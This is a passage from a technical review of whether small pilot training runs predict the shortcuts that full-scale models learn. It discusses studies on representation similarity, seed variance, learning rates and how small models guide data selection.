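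Networks that were not too large for their data had similar representations at corresponding depths, such as halfway through each network. In very wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, which Nguyen and colleagues call a block structure. A single pattern of activity accounted for most of the variation in these layers and passed almost unchanged from one to the next.

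Representations inside the block differed greatly between networks, even between two of the same design with different random starting values. Representations outside the block remained similar. So an overparameterised full-scale model may share many features with a small pilot and still have large parts that match neither the pilot nor a second full-scale run. These parts may matter little for the model's answers, since the researchers could remove some layers from the block with little loss of accuracy.

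Whether the block appears depends on the network's size relative to the amount of data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on less data, the block appeared in narrower networks too. Using a small network with all the data in a pilot could therefore remove a block that the full-scale model has, and using a large network with little data could introduce one. The original experiments used 300 passes through small image datasets, so language models may be less affected.

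The networks' answers also differed. Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 deep networks and 100 wide ones whose average accuracy was statistically indistinguishable. The two groups tended to get different images wrong, and differed much more than two groups of the same design did. On ImageNet, wide and deep networks differed significantly in accuracy on 419 of 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Most of these differences were small. Wide networks did better on classes such as seashores and libraries (74.9% against 74.6%), and deep ones on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). Nguyen and colleagues did not test which cues produced these differences.

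### Neurons that recur in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared single neurons across five copies of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and called a neuron universal if more than 0.5 remained.

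Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed this test, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in the small version. Many of the universal neurons had a clear role, such as responding to medical text or to a comma just before the current word. One made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050.

Since only the starting values differed, Gurnee and colleagues see these figures as a rough upper limit on how many neurons would match if the networks differed more, for example in size. But networks can encode the same information even when few of their neurons match, as the fur and grass example shows. Because of this, and because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, some researchers match features between models instead of neurons. They find these features with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into a larger set of features,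 only a few of them active at a time.

The few universal neurons seem to matter a great deal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that switching them off markedly changed the models' predictions, while switching off all the other neurons changed little. Universal neurons appeared early in training and mostly remained universal, but their number kept rising, especially in the deeper layers. A short pilot run would therefore produce many of them but miss those that form later.

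### The same features with different weights

Suppose two networks both encode the type of bird as c and the background as b, where +1 stands for water and −1 for land. One computes 2c + b and the other c + 2b, and each answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. Any similarity measure that compares these features across the two networks would give a perfect score. But for a waterbird on land, the first network gets +1 and answers correctly, while the second gets −1 and answers incorrectly.

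In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) built on the earlier finding that real networks can encode a core feature they hardly use. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group. They then retrained only the last layer of each network on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Accuracy after retraining shows how well the earlier layers encode the core feature.

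| Dataset and training method | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 69% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 91% | 90% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 44% | 89% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 91% | 91% |

In Izmailov and colleagues' CelebA experiments, two networks encoded hair colour about equally well, but their accuracy on the worst group differed by 47 percentage points. Comparing only the encoded features would have missed nearly all of that difference. Chest X-rays were an exception. Retraining the last layer helped little there, and the researchers suggest this was because ordinary training had already weighted the features well.

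They also tested 78 combinations of network and pretraining on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy encoded the core feature better, and the relationship was nearly linear. How much the networks used that feature was harder to predict. Many Waterbirds networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% whatever their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy before retraining, at 51%, but a lower average accuracy than the much larger ConvNeXt XLarge. A small pilot might therefore help to predict whether a better model will encode the core feature, but not whether that model will rely on it.

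Much of the core feature came from pretraining. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when only its last layer was trained on bird images from the balanced set. Training the whole network on Waterbirds beforehand raised this to only 92.9%. Randomly initialized networks did much worse, which is another reason to start the pilot from a pretrained network if the full-scale run will start from one.

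Agents can also share features but act differently. The networks in *Agent Embeddings* learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Successful networks had more similar internal activity than unsuccessful ones, but they often chose different actions. One may push left and then right while another does the reverse, and both keep the pole up. Similar features in two agents are therefore weak evidence that the agents will act alike when a shortcut fails.

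### Looking inside an agent that has seen few levels

Inspecting a pilot agent is only useful if the people inspecting it can understand its features. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent trained for about two billion time steps. They traced which parts of the screen raised or lowered its estimate of future reward, and found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

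To check that the agent used these features, the researchers edited its weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other abilities did not measurably change. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edited agent must have had some other way to detect buzzsaws, so finding one feature for an object does not mean finding all of them.

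They then trained agents on different numbers of levels. Two researchers judged whether each agent's features consistently picked out the same objects and affected the reward estimate in a sensible way. These are averages over two agents for each number of levels:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
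| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. The agents with 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level took. Hilton and colleagues propose a diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to appear if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction, such as objects or whole layouts.

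The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and their interpretability ratings were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. But the rise in performance on unseen levels does not depend on their judgement, and it supports the idea that agents trained on few levels learn different features.

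A team that saves money by training its pilot on 100 levels may therefore find shortcuts, based on background objects, that a full-scale agent would never learn. It may also miss features that the full-scale agent will use. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the team could keep the full variety of levels and reduce the number of time steps or the network size instead. A large gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones would suggest that the pilot was trained on too few levels to be worth inspecting.

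Training on more levels helps only with what varies between them. CoinRun randomises the layout but draws objects from a small set of pictures, and the early layers of the original agent seemed mostly to have memorised particular arrangements of colours. CoinRun also always puts the coin at the end of the level. The original agent's reward estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. This suggests the agent encoded coins and used them to predict reward. Yet Langosco and colleagues' agents generally ran past a coin that was not at the end. A team that found a clear coin feature in its pilot would still have to move the coin to learn whether the agent was pursuing it.

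## How much do shortcuts change with longer training, another random seed or another learning rate?

Two networks of the same size can learn different shortcuts if the pilot run stops earlier than the full-scale run, starts from different random parameters or uses a different learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Some of the resulting differences are as large as those between small and large models.

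### A preference that took billions of words to appear

Longer training can change which features a language model uses, even after it has learned to encode them. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words each and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

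They then fine-tuned every model on sentences that two rules classified equally well. One rule used a surface feature, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other used a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "ing". Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. On a cue-conflict test after fine-tuning, a model scored 1 if it always followed the linguistic feature and −1 if it always followed the surface feature.

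The researchers also fine-tuned the models on each feature alone to check that they could use it. Most could, even after little pretraining, although two of the linguistic features required pretraining on about 100 million words. But when a surface feature and a linguistic feature both fitted the data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the public model often used the linguistic feature, and it still used the surface feature much of the time.

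In a further test, Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of them:

| Words in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which most models switched rules |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
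| about 30 billion | already switching with none |

A pilot with little pretraining would therefore exaggerate both the shortcut and the number of counterexamples needed to remove it. However, the experiment does not isolate training length, because the models trained on less text were often smaller too, and the public model had also trained on news and web pages.

### Rules that change after accuracy has levelled off

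A team that stops a pilot when its accuracy on ordinary test data no longer improves may stop far too early. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front works for most sentences, but this shortcut fails on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the right question begins with "Does". The training data contained only questions for which the shortcut and the grammatical rule gave the same answer.

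Average accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules was below 40% when earlier studies had stopped training, but close to 90% after 300,000 steps. Accuracy on ordinary sentences had levelled off long before then. In a second task, which required the right verb ending, accuracy rose from below 50% to almost 80%.

The switch also depended on depth. Among networks with two to ten layers, most runs at medium depth learned the grammatical rule, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. A two-layer pilot would have correctly predicted the shortcut in a ten-layer network but would usually have been wrong about a network of medium depth.

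In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis repeated these tasks with 50 random seeds for each training set. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters and the order of its examples. Every run reached 100% accuracy on ordinary test sentences. On sentences where the shortcut fails, some runs settled on one rule, while others swung back and forth until the end of training. In the question task, all the stable runs finished at either 0% or 100% accuracy on those sentences. A pilot on an unstable run could show a strong shortcut at one checkpoint and hardly any a few thousand steps later.

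The training data mostly determined which of these happened. Besides questions, it contained statements that the network only had to copy. When none of these statements had a clause between subject and verb, such as "who doesn't sing" in the example, all 50 runs learned the shortcut. When all of them had one, most runs learned the grammatical rule. Mixtures of the two kinds produced more unstable runs, and with some mixtures the stable runs split between the two rules. Too little variety also caused instability. Runs were erratic with 5 to 20 distinct sentence structures and reliable with 50 or more. A pilot with less varied data might therefore be erratic even if the full-scale run would be stable.

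### Networks that drop a shortcut late, or return to it

In these grammar tasks, no training question contradicted the shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied a task where some training examples did. Each input was a list of five whole numbers, labeled by whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, which matched the label in 90% of training examples.

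Small transformers learned this shortcut almost at once. In all 30 runs with one layer and one attention head (the component that combines information from different positions), the model still followed it after 15,000 passes through the data. Of 30 runs with two layers and two heads, 23 learned the sum rule well enough to classify every exception in the test set correctly. Those 23 began to move away from the shortcut after between a few hundred and more than 10,000 passes. A pilot with two-layer, two-head models that stopped after a few hundred passes would have found the shortcut in nearly every run, though most of those runs would later have dropped it.

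With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 runs reached perfect accuracy on the exceptions, but 15 of those fell back to the shortcut as training continued. Two-layer networks lost their advantage in a harder variant, where the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three. A one-layer network succeeded in 15 of 30 runs on this variant, and the best two-layer network succeeded in eight.

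Chou and Hoang suggest that the two-layer networks escaped because they had learned the shortcut so well that the exceptions produced most of the remaining training signal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exceptions also produced most of the signal in the one-layer networks that never escaped. In the XOR theorem, exceptions were too rare to have this effect.

In the same experiment, none of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks learned the sum rule when the largest number matched the label only half the time and so gave no information about it. They didn't follow the shortcut either, so a team that saw poor results after randomising a shortcut would need to check whether the network was still using the shortcut or had failed to find the rule. Balancing the data did help the large image networks of Sagawa and colleagues, and Chou and Hoang's networks were tiny, so this failure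 may be limited to hard arithmetic rules.

### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested the effect of random seeds by fine-tuning the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples differed between runs.

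They tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. The most important shortcut is word overlap, which is answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. This gives the right answer for some HANS pairs and the wrong answer for others. For example, it wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor".

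On ordinary MultiNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. These were their scores on pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, with 50% expected from guessing:

| What makes word overlap fail | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| A phrase such as "by the manager" after the subject | 4% | 41% | 76% |
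| A relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| **All five types** | **5%** | **28%** | **55%** |

A pilot with one copy would almost certainly have revealed the shortcut. Even the best copy got only 55% of these pairs right, while every copy got at least 93% right where word overlap gave the correct answer. But the pilot would not have reliably shown how strongly another copy relied on the shortcut, or on which sentences. One run was enough for passive verbs, where nearly all the copies failed, but with swapped subjects and objects, one copy might do very badly and another better than chance.

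Longer fine-tuning might not make the copies more alike. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that divided them into those that used grammar fairly successfully and those that relied on word overlap. The two groups lay in separate basins, regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. A run in one basin would have to get worse at its task before reaching the other.

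### Seeds at every stage of training

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports similar variation in image recognition, medical imaging and language. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

For language, they pretrained the larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times. The HANS scores again varied widely, depending on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. If a team estimates how much shortcuts vary by fine-tuning one pretrained model many times, but its full-scale run includes new pretraining, the pilots will understate the possible range.

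D'Amour and colleagues also tested a gender shortcut. They had models rate how similar two sentences were, such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and measured how closely each model's association of professions with women followed the real share of women in those professions. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models trained in the same way. More accurate models had only slightly stronger gender associations, so the team would not have learned much about the shortcut by choosing the pilot with the best test score.

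More data and a larger network did not remove the variation between copies of an image classifier. The accuracy of fifty copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, varied less on pixelated photographs (0.8 points) but more on photographs with very low contrast (1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-50). All copies of the larger network started from the same pretrained model, so the comparison probably understates its variation.

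A larger model can be less consistent between training runs than a small one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) covers 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on a task of recognising paraphrases. After correcting for the limited size of the test set, it estimates a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. These figures measure variation in ordinary test accuracy, not in shortcut use, but they show that consistent results from pilot runs of a small model do not guarantee consistent results from a large one.

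### Sudden changes with size that may be due to chance

Variation between seeds also complicates comparisons of model sizes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. Above a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump, because the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next happened to succeed.

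They found the same split in pretrained language models. They made 80 copies of each of two Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer in each copy with random values, and continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The copies with 0.5 billion parameters formed two clusters. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above that level.

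These experiments concern skills, but shortcuts could behave the same way, since Qin and colleagues found two clusters for a shortcut and a grammatical rule. If so, a shortcut that seems to appear suddenly at a certain model size may already occur in some smaller runs. Repeating a small pilot with different seeds might then reveal the shortcut without a larger pilot. Repetition would not help below the minimum size, where no seed succeeds.

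### How many pilots are enough?

Suppose that 30% of runs adopt a certain shortcut. One pilot then reveals it with probability 0.3. The probability that eight independent pilots all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so at least one of them reveals it with probability

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94.

Rarer shortcuts need many more runs:

| Share of runs with the shortcut | Found by one pilot | Found by at least one of eight | Pilots needed for a 95% chance |
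|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 3% | 3% | 22% | 99 |

If none of eight pilot runs shows a shortcut, up to 31% of all runs could still adopt it, at the usual 95% confidence level. If two of the eight show it, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

Even with an exact figure, a team could not be sure whether its full-scale run, which it can usually afford only once, would adopt the shortcut. If the figure is also 30% at full scale, that run has a 30% chance of adopting the shortcut, however many pilots showed it. The figure may also vary with network size. In Chou and Hoang's main task, all 30 of the smallest networks kept the shortcut, but only seven of the 30 largest did.

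The team can still decide what to repair without predicting the full-scale run, by breaking every shortcut that appears in any pilot. With one pilot, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the pilot misses this shortcut and the full-scale run adopts it. With eight pilots, the chance that all of them miss it and the full-scale run adopts it falls to 1.7%. These figures assume that the pilots are independent, that each test detects the shortcut if it is there, and that small and large runs adopt it equally often.

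A run may rely on a shortcut to any degree, so the team also has to decide what counts as adopting it. Averaging over pilots would hide the variation between them. An average of 28% on HANS could come from 100 similar models or from a mixture of good and bad ones, and only in the second case might a new seed do much better. Disagreement between pilots is also useful, because it suggests that the data do not clearly favour either feature. This was the case with the near-ties between text features, where the winner sometimes changed on retraining.

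### Larger learning rates, weaker shortcuts

Unlike the seed, the learning rate is a choice, and teams often choose different rates for a pilot and a full-scale run. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of image network at different learning rates. They generally kept the rate constant within each run and stopped when the network classified every training example correctly.

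In one dataset, Colored MNIST, the shape of a handwritten digit was the core feature and its colour the shortcut. In another, Double MNIST, each image contained a dim digit that determined the label and a brighter one as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 97.5% of training images but was no help on the test images. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. These are the lowest and highest test accuracies across the rates tried:

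| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple fully connected network | 73–76% | 69–72% |
| ResNet-18 | 68–92% | 85–96% |
| ResNet-50 | 56–86% | 42–96% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 62–85% | 43–96% |

ResNet-50 relied on colour much more than the simple network did at an unsuitable learning rate, and much less at a better one. Comparing the two networks at a single learning rate could therefore suggest either that larger models use a shortcut more or that they use it less. Pham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes has this weakness.

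Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more in more powerful networks. This holds when the simple network is compared with the others in the table, but not in every comparison. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was 21 points for ResNet-18 and 11 points for the larger ResNet-50.

The effect was smaller in a more realistic test with a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group ranged from 41% to 48%. On ordinary photographs, maps of which pixels influenced the output suggested that networks trained at larger learning rates also responded less to backgrounds.

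### Why the size of a step would matter

All these networks learn the shortcut early. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a large learning rate then makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident, including on the exceptions it gets wrong. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a network favours one of two labels by a margin m, its loss is

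- log(1 + e^(−m)) if that label is right, which shrinks towards zero as m grows, and
- log(1 + e^m) if it is wrong, which is close to m for large m.

When a network follows the shortcut on data with 2.5% exceptions, the exceptions account for about 30% of the total loss at a margin of 2 and 98% at a margin of 6. At the larger margin, training acts almost as if the dataset contained only exceptions. Large steps then break up the parts of the network that detect the shortcut, while small steps let the network keep those parts and gradually memorise the exceptions.

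Test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and Barsbey and colleagues say their account is incomplete. The explanation applies most directly to networks trained repeatedly on a small dataset until they fit all of it. It is still unclear whether large learning rates weaken shortcuts in language models that see most of their text only once.

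### A pilot of the right size with the wrong settings

Teams often use lower learning rates for larger networks. If a team trains a small pilot model at a high rate and the full-scale model at a low one, the pilot may show little of a shortcut that the large model learns.

The same learning rate can have different effects in networks of different widths, so using it for both runs does not solve this problem. The maximal update parameterisation, which Vyas and colleagues used to adjust for width, is a sensible choice for pilots.

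The learning rate schedule also matters. Most large runs raise the rate at the start and lower it later. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs, starting at a high rate and lowering it to a hundredth of that value at different times. Keeping the rate high for roughly the first 1,000 steps gave almost the full benefit of a high rate. A short pilot that compresses the whole schedule might spend too few steps at a high rate and so exaggerate the shortcut. Later stages of the full-scale run that use other data or rewards can also strengthen or weaken a shortcut, as they did in Tülu 3.

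Other settings can have effects of similar size. On Colored MNIST, ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68% to 90% when only the batch size (the number of examples per training step) changed, and from 68% to 91% when only the momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) changed. Pilot runs often use smaller batches because they run on fewer chips. A team could run the pilot at two or three learning rates, including one as low as the full-scale run will use, and fix any shortcut that appears in even one of these runs.

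## How well do small models predict large ones when the training data changes?

When a team finds a shortcut in a pilot run, it can try to repair the training data by randomising the factor behind the shortcut. To know whether the repair will work, the team has to predict how the large model will respond to the changed data. The pilot model can help with this even if it doesn't behave exactly like the large one. Suppose a small classifier follows the shortcut on 40% of cue-conflict images and a large one on 20%. If the same repair halves both figures, the pilot is a good guide to the repair's effect, even though it overstates how often the large model follows the shortcut.

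Several groups have tested how well small models predict large ones by training models of different sizes on many versions of the data. They measured losses and benchmark scores, not shortcuts, but their results give some idea of how far a team can trust a small pilot run.

### Ten collections of text

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten collections of text. Six were samples of existing sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles. The other four came from selection methods, and one of these consisted of the text that seemed most harmful to performance. For each of six test sets, the researchers correlated the small models' losses with those of the 760-million-parameter models across the ten collections.

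Larger models also trained on more text, so the computation grew roughly with the square of the model's size. A model with 57 million parameters is 13 times smaller than the largest but used 175 times less computation, and its losses generally correlated highly with the large model's. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, still predicted the large model's losses well on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD (questions about a passage) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Khaddaj and colleagues describe such small models as poor predictors in their main text, but in an appendix they call the correlation on SQuAD only slightly weaker, so it is unclear how much worse the predictions were.

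These collections differ from one another far more than a repaired dataset differs from the original. A small model can do better on a quiz after training on Wikipedia than after training on computer documentation, yet show no detectable change when one factor is randomised. With only ten collections, an observed correlation of 0.9 would be consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.98.

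In a smaller experiment with subtler changes, Khaddaj and colleagues removed either up to 10% of the training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, or 25% to 75% of the images in one class. They compared a narrow ResNet-18 with one that had 64 times as many parameters. As the training data changed, the two networks' confidence in the right answer rose and fell together on four randomly chosen test images. This experiment is closer to what a repair does, but four images is a small sample.

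### Small models that only guess

Some small models predicted the large model's losses well even though their own answers were no better than guessing. This happened on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, and on COPA, another multiple-choice test.

A small model can improve without its accuracy changing, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Suppose better training data raise the probability a small model gives the right answer from 10% to 20%, while a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on that question falls from 2.30 to 1.61. A large model trained on the same data might improve enough to answer correctly.

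Small and large models' average losses can move together even when their losses on individual examples do not. On HellaSwag, the losses moved together for the great majority of questions, but on SQuAD they often did not. A pilot with a small model could therefore correctly predict the average effect of a repair on Waterbirds but mispredict its effect on images of waterbirds on land.

### Which training examples does a model depend on?

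Khaddaj and colleagues also compared how image networks of different sizes depend on individual training examples. They used a tool from *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel predicts the loss on one test image for a network trained on any subset of the training data. It does this by giving each training image a fixed weight:

predicted loss = sum of the weights of all training images in the subset.

Suppose the test image shows a cow on a beach. A training image of another cow on a beach might have an invented weight of −0.04, and one of a crab on a beach an invented weight of +0.03. Adding both to the training set would lower the predicted loss by 0.01. If many beach pictures without cows had large positive weights, that would suggest the network was relying on the background.

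The direct way to find the weights is to train networks on many random subsets of the training data, record each network's loss on the test image, and fit the weights by regression. That takes many training runs, so Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK, an approximation that estimates the weights from the gradients of a few fully trained networks.

Researchers score a datamodel by training new networks on random subsets of the training data. For each test image, they rank the subsets by actual loss and by predicted loss, then compute the rank correlation between the two rankings. The score is the average correlation over test images. If the actual order of four subsets is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the predicted order is 2, 1, 3, 4, the correlation for that image is 0.8.

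The researchers calculated datamodels from networks of several widths and scored each by how well its predictions matched the actual losses of the largest network. On ImageNet, the score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks about 1,000 times smaller than the largest. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

Both ImageNet scores are low in absolute terms. TRAK is a rough approximation, and training twice on the same subset gives two different losses, a difference that no datamodel can predict. *Datamodels* avoided both problems on CIFAR-10 by fitting the weights directly and averaging the results of 100 networks for each subset, and its predictions were nearly perfect. The small networks therefore preserved most of what TRAK could measure, which was only a small part of how the large network depends on its data. Khaddaj and colleagues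 accept that a better method might show a different relationship with model size.

Choosing training data with a small model was harder than these correlations suggest. The researchers used datamodels from language models of various sizes to select text for a 760-million-parameter model. Every selection beat a random one on SQuAD and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. But the benefit began to shrink when the smaller model's computation fell to a quarter of the large one's.

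### Picking the better of two datasets

Teams often only need to know which of two datasets will lead to the better model. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models to measure how often results from small models predict this correctly. They used 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. Their main measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections in which the same collection gives better results at the small size and at 1 billion parameters.

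Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two training collections would produce the better large model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results from several small sizes and extrapolating it. Unlike a ranking at one size, extrapolation can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another as models grow, but none of the eight methods did better than the single-size ranking.

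Decision accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks. It was higher where scores differed widely between collections, or where retraining with another seed changed the score little. Shortcut use often varies a lot between seeds, as it did across the 100 copies of BERT, so a single pilot may well predict it less reliably than ordinary scores.

Magnusson and colleagues advise teams to record the probability a small model gives the right answer, not just whether it picks that answer. On two programming benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. The same change may not help with a weak pilot's cue-conflict test. The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted the winner about as well as the probability of the right one, so these probabilities seem to reflect mainly whether a small model has read similar text. A cue-conflict test has to compare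 two answers, and on about half of the benchmarks, measures that compare right and wrong answers needed larger models to become as useful as these probabilities.

### Rankings that flip with the learning rate

At each size, Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every collection. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that real teams tune the settings to the dataset they choose, so a dataset that wins under fixed settings may lose after tuning. In one test, a model with 125 million parameters did better when trained on a standard web collection than on a version with more of the repeated text removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order.

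Their explanation considers a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on test data by about

−η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature.

Alignment measures how far the training data push the model in a direction that also helps on the test data. Curvature measures how much a large step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 8, and dataset B has 0.8 and 2. At η = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0096 with A and 0.0079 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.1, it falls by 0.06 with A and 0.07 with B.

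Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that alignment determines the ranking. They proved that a simple type of network with fixed random features ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one if it is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough. They then compared 23 datasets on small models and on a larger one whose settings they tuned separately for each dataset.

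*Olmix* (2026) ran a similar comparison for different mixtures of the same sources. The table converts the rank correlations from *Olmix* and from Wang and colleagues into the approximate share of pairs that the small model puts in the right order, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Comparison | Size of small model | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million | not given | about 80% |
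| *Olmix* | 1 million | 0.73 | about 77% |
| *Olmix* | 30 million | 0.90 | about 86% |
| Wang and colleagues, usual learning rate | 70–125 million | below 0.75 | below 78% |
| Wang and colleagues, low learning rate | 70–125 million | above 0.92 | above 88% |

The largest models in these comparisons had about 1 billion parameters or fewer. The studies also used different datasets and measures, so small differences between rows mean little. But at the usual learning rate, Wang and colleagues' result is close to the 80% figure they criticise. Their low learning rates look like a real improvement for choosing between datasets, at least when a model sees its data only once, as in all their experiments.

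The advice to use a very low learning rate could mislead a team looking for shortcuts. Low learning rates strengthened shortcuts in image networks, and a model that learns so slowly may learn only the simplest features. It seems safer to run separate pilots, using a very low rate to rank datasets and realistic rates to find shortcuts.

### Changes that only a large model responds to

A change to the data can also barely affect a small model but greatly affect a larger one. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with biographies of invented people (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*). When they kept the share of biographies fixed, models below a certain size recalled almost none of the facts, while somewhat larger models recalled most of them.

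Longer training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. It began to learn them only when they made up about 30% of the text.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model minimizes its loss by using its capacity where each additional unit helps most, and for a small model that is always the web text. Once the model is large enough, the gains from web text diminish and the biographies become worth learning. This resembles the ranking of features by utility in Huang and colleagues' theorem. The required share of biographies fell with model size along a predictable curve, so researchers can estimate the threshold from small models only if they test several sizes.

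A team that adds a small set of corrective examples could therefore see no benefit in its pilot and abandon a fix that would have worked at full scale. The risk is probably greatest when the examples teach the model something new, and smaller when they only discourage it from using a cue it already encodes.

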